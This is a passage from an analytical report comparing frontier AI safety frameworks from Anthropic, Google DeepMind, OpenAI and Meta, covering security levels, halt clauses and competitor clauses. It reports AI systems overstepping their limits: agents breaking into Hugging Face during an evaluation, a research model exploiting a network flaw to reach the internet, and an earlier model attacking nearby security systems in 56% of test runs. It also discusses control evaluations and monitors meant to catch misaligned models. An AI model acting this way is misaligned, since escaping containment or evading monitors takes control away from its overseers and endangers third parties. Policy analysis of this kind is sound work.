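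How much this change matters depends on how many people can get access to systems that process model weights. Anthropic gives no number and doesn't explain which systems count. The change is modest if a few dozen people can get access, but if most of the technical staff can, the remaining promise mainly covers the employees least able to steal the weights.

#### Anthropic's reason

Anthropic argued that the dangers behind ASL-3 don't call for protection against these insiders. For weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which it thought more likely to result from a jailbreak that works on almost any question than from theft. It therefore saw little added risk from the few employees who could steal the weights. For AI research, it worried mainly that a model might sabotage the company from inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

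The argument about weapons has some force. A jailbreak posted online can reach thousands of people within hours, while an employee who steals the weights risks prison and has to find someone able to run the model. But even one thief could supply many users. An employee who published the weights would give everyone a copy without filters, which Anthropic couldn't fix the way it can fix a jailbreak.

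If theft adds little to the danger, it is also unclear why ASL-3 should require security against outside thieves. Anthropic could answer that outside criminals far outnumber disloyal employees, which is true, but the employees start much closer to the weights. The argument about AI research has a similar problem. Anthropic says that the danger there generally doesn't depend on theft, yet it still requires the ASL-3 Security Standard for models that can automate an entry-level researcher's work.

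#### Whether Anthropic fitted the standard to its security

On 22 May, eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the lower weapons threshold. Anthropic had not applied the standard to a model before. Critics concluded that the company had lowered the standard to match the security it had ready.

The timing and direction of the change support them. Just before Anthropic had to show that it met the standard, the revision reduced what it had to show. If the old footnote was only unclear, Anthropic could have clarified it by promising more. It could also have kept the old wording, said which part it hadn't yet met, and relied on the framework's provisions for temporary measures.

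But the timing doesn't prove that Anthropic would have failed the old standard. A company applying a standard for the first time has to decide whom it covers, so an honest clarification would probably also have come in the last few days. Anthropic might have met the old promise, which covered only "most" insider risk. In October 2024 it had planned to simulate attacks by insiders and to limit access to the weights, and said that many of its planned security measures were already in place. It may also still have controls on the insiders that the standard excludes.

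The evidence therefore shows that Anthropic weakened its security requirement shortly before it had to meet it. Determining whether it needed to do so would require an account of its security in May 2025, measured against the old footnote. The change narrowed the scope of the commitment, and Anthropic announced it by giving the old wording, the new scope and the reason. The new version is more precise about who counts as an insider, which makes it easier to see what Anthropic no longer promises.

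### Google DeepMind's security levels

Google DeepMind describes its security using a five-level scale from a 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professionals who make moderate efforts or pick targets opportunistically. Level 3 should stop organised cybercrime groups and insiders. Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by leading state hackers, and level 5 should stop most of their top-priority operations.

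The first version of Google DeepMind's framework already had security tiers. In version 2.0, the company used RAND's security levels and assigned one to each misuse threshold.

| Threshold | What the model can do | RAND level | Google DeepMind's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift 1 | Help people with few resources cause mass casualties | 2 | Such people are unlikely to be able to steal the weights |
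| Cyber autonomy 1 | Make complete attacks on poorly defended organisations much cheaper | 2 | Defences may also improve, and more security would slow innovation |
| Cyber uplift 1 | Make high-impact attacks at least ten times cheaper | 2 | The same |
| Machine learning R&D uplift 1 | Substantially speed up AI progress | 3 | A thief could go on to build more powerful models |
| Machine learning R&D autonomy 1 | Fully automate AI research at a competitive cost | 4 | A thief could soon have far more powerful models |

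Google DeepMind's argument doesn't seem to justify setting the security level for weapons so low. The company argues that the model would most help people with few resources, who can't easily steal it. But a criminal group could steal the weights and sell or publish them for others to use, and Google DeepMind itself says that a leak of these weights "could be highly damaging". Anthropic's ASL-3 security, which applies to a comparable danger, has to stop organised cybercrime and corporate espionage, which are closer to the attackers at RAND's level 3.

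Google DeepMind recommends these security levels but doesn't commit to them. It describes them as the minimum that "the field of frontier AI should apply" and says that its own adoption may depend on whether other companies adopt similar measures. It also says it may change a level if it decides that the benefits of releasing a model's weights openly outweigh the risks. It expects its own security to exceed the recommended levels in many cases.

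Two smaller choices by Google DeepMind add flexibility. It asks for security "generally aligned" with a given level, and it follows RAND's principles without adopting the specific measures RAND lists. The second choice is reasonable, because RAND warned that the measures were neither a complete standard nor something to comply with line by line. But an outsider who compared the company's security with RAND's list couldn't show that it had fallen below its recommended level.

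Google DeepMind described the changes as "stronger security protocols" in its post announcing version 2.0, and made clear that the levels were recommendations. Version 2.0 matches a level to each threshold, which is more specific than tiers alone and shows which abilities the company considers most dangerous if a model is stolen. Each level is a weak commitment, though, because "recommend" is among the weakest verbs on Zhu's scale.

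### Google DeepMind's safety cases

Google DeepMind made firmer promises about releasing models. When a model reaches a threshold for misuse, the company develops safeguards such as training the model to refuse, filtering requests and detecting misuse. It then tests them and builds a safety case, which must account for how likely misuse is and how much harm it would do. An internal governance body must find the case adequate before *general availability*, meaning public release for ordinary use without significant restrictions. After release, the company updates the case as it attacks its own safeguards and learns more about the threats.

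A safety case for a model that could help make a biological weapon might claim that a novice can't get usable instructions from it. The company could support the claim with tests of the model's refusals, a report on how long experts needed to get past the filters, and an estimate of how many people would try. A reviewer could accept the first two and reject the third. A company that wrote only "we have applied appropriate safeguards" would give the reviewer much less to examine.

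The first version required this kind of process at one of its deployment protection levels. Version 2.0 tightened the commitment by extending the process to every misuse threshold. Google DeepMind said it thought every critical capability deserved the same thorough process.

The change also removed the first version's higher level for risks where the company had to prevent access to an ability altogether. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind says that the new process "extends naturally" to those risks. That may be true, since a safety case for a very dangerous ability could conclude that nobody should have access to it. But the framework no longer sets a stricter requirement in advance, and the internal body decides in each case how much protection is enough.

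The procedure also doesn't require an approved safety case before employees use a model internally, or before a restricted preview for selected customers, since a preview isn't general availability. The restrictions on a preview may well make it safer, but a trusted partner can still misuse a model or lose its password to someone who will.

In its tentative section on deceptive alignment, Google DeepMind also suggests safety cases, in which developers would argue either that a model can't substantially undermine human control or that automated monitoring would catch it if it tried. To support the second argument, developers would run a *control evaluation*, a demanding test of whether the safeguards still work against a model that is actively trying to get round them.

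### OpenAI's High standard

In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI specifies which safeguards a model must have when it reaches High capability, depending on the danger.

| Danger | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Required | Required before external release | Not listed |
| Cyberattacks | Required | Required for external release | Required for large-scale internal use |
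| AI self-improvement | Required | Not listed | Not listed |

A *misaligned* model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. OpenAI includes misalignment among the dangers it lists for cyberattacks because a model with strong hacking skills could break out of the systems meant to contain it and undermine the company's defences against every other risk.

The security part of the standard lists practices that OpenAI "will require", such as strict limits on who can reach a model, multi-factor authentication, round-the-clock monitoring and regular outside audits. These are firm promises, and some are easy to check. But OpenAI doesn't say which attackers the controls have to stop, so a reader can't tell whether they should be enough against, say, an organised criminal group. Anthropic's ASL-3 specifies the attackers but leaves the measures open.

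OpenAI has to show that its safeguards against misuse deal with every plausible route to severe harm, using one or more of three claims. It can argue that users can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring would stop them before they did unacceptable harm, or that it gives access only to people who won't misuse it. For each claim, OpenAI suggests safeguards and ways to test them. For monitoring, it could measure how often the monitors miss an attack, how long staff take to fix a known jailbreak, or how many accounts an expert can open without detection.

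The standard for misaligned models works the same way. OpenAI could argue that a model lacks the ability to act on its own, that it reliably follows human values or instructions, that people and other models would catch it misbehaving, or that it can't reach the tools it would need. One suggested test is to train an agent to be as hostile as possible and see whether the monitors detect what it does.

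OpenAI calls these examples "illustrative" and says that many of the techniques need further research, so it could drop any of them without breaking its framework. It does promise to identify the safeguards that a particular release needs, choose how to measure each one and set a threshold for how well it must work. That makes each assessment more disciplined, but the framework doesn't include the thresholds, and they can differ from one release to the next.

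#### How OpenAI judges whether the safeguards are enough

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It considers the model's abilities, how they could cause harm, the evidence that the safeguards work, and the existing risk from other companies' models. It can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

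The Beta's simpler rule required a model to score Medium or lower with its safeguards in place. In its change log, OpenAI calls rerunning the same ability tests on the protected model a "flawed approach".

OpenAI is right that a test score after refusal training can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose an unprotected model answers 80% of the questions in a test on biological weapons, and training it to refuse brings this down to 5%. An attacker might still find a way of asking that gets past the refusals, and the model would then be as dangerous as before. The score also leaves out any monitoring that would catch the attacker. Under version 2, OpenAI has to measure both how hard it is to break the refusals and how quickly it would notice.

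But the flaw was in the test, and OpenAI also dropped the Medium limit. The Beta described what a Medium model could do, so readers could compare a protected model's results with that description. OpenAI could have kept the limit and required the model to stay within it even when experts attacked the safeguards. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" comes with no comparable description of the risk that may remain.

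OpenAI therefore became stricter about the kinds of evidence it considers and looser about the limit for release, which used to be a fixed level. OpenAI listed the two changes separately in its change log. It described the new approach to testing safeguards as an improvement and said it dropped the Medium level because the term was unused, but didn't mention that Medium had been the limit for release.

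The gap is wider for AI self-improvement. The Beta's limit applied to every category, so a model that scored High for acting on its own, which then included AI research, couldn't be released until safeguards had brought it down to Medium. In version 2, a model at the new High level for AI research needs only the security controls, unless it also reaches High for another danger. OpenAI describes this level as a sign that self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate", though it can argue that the ability does no direct harm to outsiders and that theft is the main worry. Anthropic, by contrast, requires a written case about misaligned goals, as well as security, at its first threshold for AI research.

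## What a company promises to do when safeguards are not ready

Safeguards can take months to build, and a model may cross a threshold before they exist. In that case, a company can promise not to release the model, not to let its own staff use it, not to train it further, or to reduce the risk with temporary measures until the proper ones are ready.

Each promise addresses a different risk. Holding back a release stops customers from misusing a model, but it doesn't stop a thief from taking the weights. Ending internal use also limits what a misbehaving model can do inside the company. Stopping training keeps a model from becoming more dangerous, but it doesn't protect the weights that already exist, and the company loses ground to rivals that keep training. Temporary measures can help with all these risks, as long as the company doesn't accept weak ones.

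| Framework | Release | Internal use | Further training | Temporary measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 | Delay | No separate halt | Pause | None named |
| Anthropic 2.2 | Withhold or withdraw without ASL-3 safeguards or an equivalent | No separate halt | Pause until ASL-3 security is in place | Allowed if they give the same assurance |
| OpenAI Beta | Only at Medium or below | No separate halt | Only at High or below | Any that lower the rating |
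| OpenAI 2 | Only with sufficient safeguards | Extra safeguards for large-scale use at High in cyber | Halt at Critical until a standard exists | None named |
| Google DeepMind 1.0 | Hold, or add protocols | No separate halt | Hold, or add protocols | More precise tests, for example |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 | Safety case before general availability, possible hold | No separate halt | Possible hold | Left to a response plan |
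| Meta 1.1 | None at High or Critical | Core research team at High, a few experts at Critical | Stop at Critical | None named |

### Anthropic's pause

In version 1.0, Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay release if its safeguards fell behind, and to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause.

From version 2.0, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the company several remedies. Version 2.2, the text in force when the EU duties began, sets them out for a model that needs ASL-3 safeguards the company can't implement immediately. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, may approve interim measures that are faster or simpler but give "the same level of assurance" as ASL-3. Anthropic could block some of the model's answers, switch users to a weaker model for a dangerous subject, or keep the weights on an isolated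 network.

If interim measures can't adequately reduce the risk, which Anthropic calls unlikely, it promises to withdraw the model from use or, if the problem is security, to delete the weights. If a model needs ASL-3 security, Anthropic also promises not to train any equally or more capable model until that security is in place.

If a model crosses a capability threshold halfway through training and the required security is still three months away, version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy requires the company to stop training for those three months. Version 2.2 also requires it to stop, because further training would produce a model at least as capable as the one that crossed the threshold. It also requires the company to protect the half-trained weights in the meantime or delete them.

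Anthropic might be able to shorten the pause under version 2.2, which gives an isolated network that meets the ASL-3 standard as an example of an interim security measure. If the company could train the model on such a network, it could argue that the standard was already in place and resume within weeks. This would be consistent with the rule's purpose if the network really was that secure.

If filters against misuse were not ready, version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy let the company pause scaling "and/or" delay release, so it could arguably have kept training the model without releasing it. Version 2.2 clearly allows further training without the filters, as long as ASL-3 security is in place.

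#### Whether the new clause is weaker

This can be called a loosening mainly because Anthropic now judges whether a substitute is good enough. The ASL-3 standards also require work such as mapping threats and planning audits, and a faster measure would presumably skip some of it. Two executives would then have less evidence for deciding whether the measure provides "the same level of assurance". The clause is also inconsistent, because it requires interim measures to match ASL-3 but applies the stronger restrictions only if those measures fail to "adequately mitigate risk", which is a lower standard.

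Anthropic also weakened its preparations for a pause. In version 2.2, it replaced the promise about finances with one to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" that pauses may happen. Even if its staff expect a pause, a company that hasn't budgeted for one will find it harder to carry out.

The best argument for the new clause is that a pause alone would leave a dangerous model under inadequate security for three months. Interim measures would help protect the weights from theft during that time. If customers were already using the model, Anthropic could also block answers about pathogens within hours and keep the rest of the service running. And if a company's only remedy is very costly, it has a strong incentive to decide that the model hasn't crossed the threshold.

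Anthropic's 2024 claim that it had kept its central commitment is fairly accurate for training, since its policy still included the pause, in more specific terms. It moderately loosened its commitment on release by replacing a fixed requirement with one that it can satisfy by its own judgment. It removed the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do only in version 3.0, in February 2026.

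### OpenAI's limits on development

The Beta limited release to models rated Medium or below and further development to models rated High or below. Both limits also applied to forecasts, so OpenAI had to act once it expected a model to reach a level. It described pausing as a last resort that might still be necessary. The limit on development allowed work that made a model safer.

In one of the Beta's worked examples, staff discover a better way of prompting a model, and OpenAI then expects the model to reach Critical for cyberattacks within six months. The company stops training the model until safeguards can keep the risk at High. It also tightens security against the attackers who would now want the weights and, if it can find qualified outside auditors, asks them to check the result before the model reaches Critical.

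If the model with security three months away has reached High, the Beta bars OpenAI from releasing it but not from training it, even though OpenAI would already have broken its promise to strengthen security by that point. Version 2 also requires security controls while OpenAI develops a High model but doesn't require it to stop if they are missing. Anthropic would have to stop at a comparable point.

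If a model is rated Critical, the Beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to stop everything except safety work until safeguards bring the rating back to High. Version 2 requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". The halt can therefore end once OpenAI has written the standard, before it has built anything. A separate rule still requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but OpenAI could write the standard within a week, argue that partial security was sufficient, and resume training.

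The new clause is stricter in some ways. It applies to every Critical model until a standard exists, however well OpenAI has protected the model, and it makes no exception for safety work. But it lacks the Beta's fixed limit on the remaining risk. OpenAI also dropped a requirement for dependable evidence that a Critical model wouldn't start dangerous tasks unless explicitly told to. Version 2 requires, more generally, that the company's approach be robust to misaligned models.

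Version 2 tightened OpenAI's framework by adding cyber safeguards for large-scale internal use. The Beta's release limit had covered only release for external impact, not use by the company's own staff.

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework had no standard for Critical, but OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. As with Anthropic's delay in defining ASL-4, waiting had some merit, but it meant that OpenAI would write its most important standard when it had a valuable model ready and the most to lose from a delay. Even for High, which did have a standard, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found it unclear how much assurance OpenAI would need.

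### Google DeepMind's "may" and Meta's "stop"

In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind promised either a hold or additional protocols, such as more precise tests, so that no model would reach a threshold without the right security. More precise tests can't help with a model that has already crossed the threshold, so under this clause Google DeepMind would have little alternative to a hold for the model in the example.

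Under version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind writes a response plan when a model triggers an early warning. If the available safeguards may not be enough, the plan "may involve" putting deployment or development on hold. The company would therefore have to write a plan for the model in the example, but it could continue training without breaking its framework. This is a clear loosening, and Google DeepMind's stricter rule on safety cases makes up for only part of it, and only for general release. In March 2025, METR still counted the company among those with conditions for halting development, although the framework says only that a plan "may" include a halt.

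Meta's first framework has the bluntest rules. For a High model the rule is "do not release", and only a core research team may have access. For a Critical model it is "stop development", and only a small number of experts may have access. In the example, Meta could train a High model throughout the three months but would have to stop at once if the model were Critical.

Meta's rules for Critical models apply in fewer cases than their wording suggests, because a model is Critical only if it would "uniquely enable" one of Meta's threat scenarios and the company can't reduce the risk for the planned release. Meta also promises to protect such a model from theft only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". None of the other three companies puts this limit on protecting its most dangerous models.

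### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical clause

The first real test of OpenAI's halt clause came in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Astra, a model OpenAI was still developing, was not involved, but within weeks there was a separate question of whether it reached the Critical level.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It introduced stricter security, including isolated test environments, limits on network access and monitoring of the model's reasoning, and paused only the work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown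 as required by the framework.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a fuller account. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run and a significant share of the work on Astra were still on hold. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. These measures delayed OpenAI's work and cost it money.

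OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra as the company's first Critical model on 1 September. OpenAI had restarted the large training run on 28 August, and it released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

#### Whether OpenAI kept to the clause

Whether OpenAI complied depends on when the duty to halt began. If it began on 7 August, OpenAI should have stopped developing Astra until it had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI could answer that it did so the same day, by listing the new security requirements. If the duty began only with the formal designation on 1 September, the requirements were already in place and OpenAI did not have to halt. Both readings favour OpenAI because it decides when to designate a model and what counts as a specified standard.

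OpenAI based the release on the general test in version 2, concluding that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It said the safeguards had to cover both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. This requirement is the closest the announcement comes to a Critical standard.

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get past its refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. To further guard against malicious users, OpenAI added filters, stricter limits for accounts it considered risky, and a rule that only a small group of testers would get the advanced hacking abilities at first. The filters may well catch most of the requests that Astra fails to refuse, but OpenAI left further results to a later report.

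To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI built an evaluation based on the Hugging Face break-in. It gave a model a very hard task and the chance to attack nearby security systems instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs without the usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI also added monitors that can stop the model while it works. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), a flagged task stops outright for customers who use the model through OpenAI's API.

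This is substantial evidence that Astra is safer than the model before it, but weaker evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, because version 2 has no equivalent of the Beta's Medium limit for release. OpenAI might have met that limit, since the Beta allowed restricted access as a safeguard, but it would have had to show that it did.

#### Halts after incidents, and the missing revision

Security incidents led to the longest stops in training. OpenAI linked the two-week pause mainly to the Hugging Face break-in. On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a network flaw to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Version 2 doesn't require either halt. If safeguards don't work as expected, it requires OpenAI only to check the information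 and review whether the safeguards are sufficient.

OpenAI had expected to update its framework before a model reached Critical, but it did not. In August it announced a rewrite, for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework, but the rewrite isn't in Zhu's collection of framework texts, which runs to September 2026. OpenAI therefore released its first Critical model under a framework that still required a halt until someone specified the standard.

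OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post from November 2026, describes the company's safeguards for research, internal use and release. IT之家 reported that OpenAI now uses safety cases that require stronger evidence of a model's alignment throughout training, and that it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

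## Clauses that let a company relax its safeguards when a competitor does

A competitor clause lets a company lower its own safeguards if another company has released an equally dangerous model without them. People who want to misuse AI can then turn to that model, so the cautious company may lose customers without preventing much harm. OpenAI added such a clause to its framework in April 2025, and Anthropic already had one.

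### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's clause is in section 4.3 of version 2, under the heading "Marginal risk". It concerns a developer that "might develop or release" a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that this could greatly increase the risk of severe harm in the world and limit how far its own safeguards can reduce it. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm that such a scenario has occurred", it could adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if:

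- it judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- it keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", to avoid a race to the bottom, and shares information to support this claim.

Under these conditions, OpenAI can't use a rival's unprotected hacking model as a reason to weaken its filters on biology, and it can't drop all its safeguards because a rival has none. It must also disclose any change.

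But the conditions leave a lot to OpenAI's judgment. The company decides whether the overall risk has risen meaningfully, and it has to share evidence only for the comparison with its rival. If one competitor has weak safeguards and four have strong ones, OpenAI could set its own just above the weakest. The clause also applies when a rival merely develops a dangerous model, while OpenAI's post announcing version 2 mentions only rivals that release one. A model that a competitor keeps to itself doesn't help the public do harm, so it is a poor reason to weaken safeguards against misuse.

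OpenAI may be able to accept weaker safeguards without using the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and the public evidence about their safeguards. The conditions in section 4.3 don't apply to this judgment. The group could decide that fairly weak safeguards are enough because a rival has already raised the baseline risk, and OpenAI could then release the model without announcing any adjustment. OpenAI could argue that section 4.3 governs every reduction in its requirements, but outsiders would struggle to tell a reduction from an ordinary judgment because the framework sets no fixed level for safeguards against misuse.

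The post lists the clause among the main changes in version 2 and gives its conditions, so OpenAI did not make this change silently.

### Earlier provisions

A footnote in the first version of Anthropic's framework allowed a model to move down from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if society's defences improved or dangerous information became more widely available. Other companies' language models didn't count towards this, because Anthropic argued that a catastrophic risk from their models would not make the same risk acceptable from its own.

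The same document had an exception for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic could imagine "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" if, for example, a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help to prevent it. An ordinary commercial rival would hardly have met that description. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governments and would make its case publicly as far as possible. The exception assumed that Anthropic's models could help stop a catastrophe, whereas a competitor clause assumes that a company's models would add little to the risk of one.

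Version 2.0, from October 2024, replaced this exception with a competitor clause in a footnote, which remained in version 2.2. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer has passed or is about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent measures, and this poses "a serious risk for the world". The stated reason is that Anthropic would add little to the risk. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. It would not have to stay ahead of the rival or show that total risk had not risen.

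Anthropic's footnote is attached to the rule on changing its policy, which requires the board's approval and a public update before any change takes effect. The company would therefore probably have to announce a reduction in its safeguards, though this isn't explicit in the footnote.

Anthropic was less open than OpenAI about adding its clause. In the changelog for version 2.0, it wrote that it had made "a number of changes" to its procedural commitments, which had included the emergency exception, but the examples it gave concern governance and expert advice, so it at best partly announced the change.

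Google DeepMind's provision was the broadest. In version 2.0 of its framework, the company reasoned that some safeguards would do little for society if only one company adopted them, and said its own adoption of the protocols might depend on what others did. The provision did not require a rival to have released a dangerous model, and Google DeepMind set itself no conditions. Meta's framework, published at about the same time, reaches a similar result through its definition of Critical risk. To meet that definition, a model has to "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and it arguably no longer does so once a competitor's model enables the same scenario.

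| Framework | What others must have done | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 | Brought the world close to a global catastrophe | Consult governments and make its case publicly where possible |
| Anthropic 2.2 | Passed a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 | Failed to adopt similar protocols | Nothing specified |
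| OpenAI 2 | Developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Confirm this, keep overall risk from rising meaningfully, announce the change and stay more protective |

OpenAI's clause was therefore a more explicit version of an idea that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already adopted, with the strictest conditions of the three. But it loosened OpenAI's own framework. The Beta's limits on release and development depended on how OpenAI rated its own model, while version 2 made the requirements depend partly on what others do. This gave the company a permission it didn't have before, so an added provision doesn't always make a framework stricter.

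### The argument for competitor clauses

The case for these clauses rests on four premises:

1. A company should judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists.
2. Once a rival has released a comparable model without safeguards, one company's restraint adds little safety.
3. Restraint costs a company influence that it could use to make AI safer.
4. The company can judge fairly whether a rival has changed the situation.

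If all four are true, a company that kept its full safeguards would pay a high price for almost no benefit.

#### Whether marginal risk is the right measure

An AI company can argue that its safeguards make little difference if its competitors lack them, just as a shop that stops selling matches does little to prevent arson if every other shop on the street still sells them. But every company can make this argument, so all of them could end up relaxing their safeguards.

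Suppose five companies release models in turn, and each adds 5% to the existing risk. If the risk starts at 100, it rises to 105, then to about 110, 116, 122 and 128. The total increase is about 28%, although each company truthfully reported a small one. If all five then release another model and each again adds 5%, the risk reaches about 163.

Each of these releases could satisfy OpenAI's condition on overall risk if a 5% increase doesn't count as meaningful, because the clause doesn't specify a starting point for measuring the increase. The second release would break a 10% limit measured from the original level, since it would bring the total increase to 10.25%.

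A defender could reply that the increases in risk would get smaller. Someone who wants instructions for making a pathogen needs only one model that gives them, so the fifth such model adds less danger than the first. If the first release added 5% and each later one added half as much as the one before, the total would rise by only about 10%. This is plausible for models that give the same help and are equally easy to misuse. But other dangers overlap much less. Each new model gives thieves another set of weights to steal and has filters with their own weaknesses, and one that speeds up AI research adds another company in which people could lose control of a model.

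Companies could avoid the problem by measuring from a fixed date, as they already do for some thresholds. OpenAI compares a model's help to novices with the tools of 2021. For its lower weapons threshold, Anthropic compares models with online resources from 2023, and says it does so to learn how much risk the current generation of models is creating. Rivals' models affect these companies' decisions later, when they choose which safeguards are enough. A company can therefore conclude that its model is dangerous compared with the world before such models, and then decide that it needs weaker protection because others have released similar ones.

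#### Whether restraint still helps after a rival's release

The case for relaxing safeguards to match a competitor depends partly on whether anyone can undo the competitor's release. If the competitor publishes the weights of a model that can coach novices through making a known pathogen, people will keep copies for good, and other companies' filters can no longer keep that help out of reach. But if the competitor runs the model on its own servers, it can add filters or withdraw the model, perhaps because a government tells it to. A company that relaxed its safeguards in the meantime could then have the weakest on the market.

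OpenAI's clause deals with this fairly well because it requires the company to stay more protective than its rival, so OpenAI would have to respond if the rival improved its safeguards. Anthropic's footnote has no such requirement.

Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, responded to OpenAI's revision by warning that the race to the bottom was speeding up, Goldman and Kahn reported. The worry is that each company will use a rival's lower standard to justify lowering its own. Defenders of OpenAI can point to the requirement that its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's, which the company included to address this worry.

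That requirement limits the race but doesn't prevent it. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 100, and one company scores 40 while four others score 80. If the four have a clause like OpenAI's, each could drop to 41 and still be above the weakest company, but the average would fall from 72 to about 41. If the weakest company then dropped to 20, the others could follow it to 21. OpenAI's condition on overall risk should prevent this, because four large companies halving their safeguards would surely add meaningful risk. But each company assesses only its own reduction, so the problem of the five releases returns. Tegmark's warning is therefore fair about where these clauses push companies, even if OpenAI's version makes the decline slower and easier to see.

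#### Whether restraint costs influence

In version 3.0 of its framework, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others raced ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do the same safety research. The argument has some basis, since work on the most capable models requires access to them, and a company that stops building them will eventually have to study other companies' models from the outside.

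The argument for these clauses has no obvious limit. Any company that considers itself more responsible than its rivals can use it to justify almost any release, and most companies probably see themselves that way. The competitive harm from holding back also depends on how long the company waits. A leading company is unlikely to lose its place in the industry by delaying a release for three months to finish a set of filters, but it might if it paused indefinitely.

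A company can also gain influence by withholding a finished model, because the sacrifice makes its warning believable. Anthropic originally hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act. In its post on version 3.0, Anthropic says this mostly did not happen, because its tests left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that uncertainty weakened its case to others. But Anthropic had responded to the uncertainty by adding safeguards and releasing its models, so its experience is little evidence of how governments would react if a company kept a valuable model off the market.

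The argument also applies better to some safeguards than to others. A company that delays a release may lose customers and research funding. Weaker protection against theft saves money and inconvenience but adds little to the company's influence, so the argument gives little support to clauses that cover security.

#### Whether the company can judge fairly

The company applying the clause benefits from finding its rival careless. It also has limited evidence, because companies publish little about their safeguards and have good reason to keep security measures secret. Anthropic says in version 3.0's appendix on competitors that it will often know too little to tell which situation it is in, and will then have to rely on its own judgment.

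Defenders can argue that publicity makes up for some of the bias. Under OpenAI's clause, competitors, journalists and researchers would learn of an adjustment and could challenge it. The rival would have a strong motive to object if OpenAI misdescribed the rival's safeguards. This scrutiny is a check on the comparison between the two companies, but a weaker one on the claim that overall risk has not risen, which OpenAI doesn't have to support with published evidence.

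The four premises together make a fairly good case for relaxing filters after a rival has published a dangerous model's weights, because the release is permanent and easy to confirm. The case is much weaker when the rival keeps its model on its own servers, or when there is little evidence about its safeguards.

### Google DeepMind's comparisons with other models

In September 2025, Google DeepMind made comparisons with rivals part of how it decides whether risks are acceptable. Version 3.0 of its framework no longer says that the company's adoption of safeguards might depend on what others do. It says instead that some safeguards would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection.

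Google DeepMind says that a safety case for misuse risks could take into account the abilities and safeguards of other public models. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the company says, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low". It can also accept a level of security that matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models, and may adjust its recommended security levels if a model is no more capable than public models with weaker security.

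Matching a rival's safeguards is easier than keeping stronger ones, as OpenAI must. The start-up that published its weights has no security against theft, so any protection would match it under this wording. That may be reasonable if Google DeepMind's model can do nothing more than the published one. But the wording covers models with "similar capabilities or risk profiles", and a similar model could still do more harm if stolen.

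When Google DeepMind judges whether a model that speeds up AI research is safe to deploy, its listed factors don't include other companies' models. This makes sense, because a model that escapes control inside Google is no less dangerous if a rival has a similar one. Google DeepMind still considers other companies' models when deciding how to secure such a model's weights.

The new text is harder to use as a general excuse than version 2.0, because Google DeepMind has to make the case for a particular model and an internal body has to approve it. But the company doesn't have to tell the public that a comparison influenced a release. It aims to inform governments if a model at a threshold poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, though it might well decide that this doesn't apply if it has judged the model's marginal risk to be low.

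Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework kept the statement about industry-wide protection. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, which dates that version to 17 April 2026, calls it an improvement overall but says the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. This matters for comparisons with rivals, because outsiders can't check a comparison if they don't know the company has made it.

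### Anthropic's version 3.0

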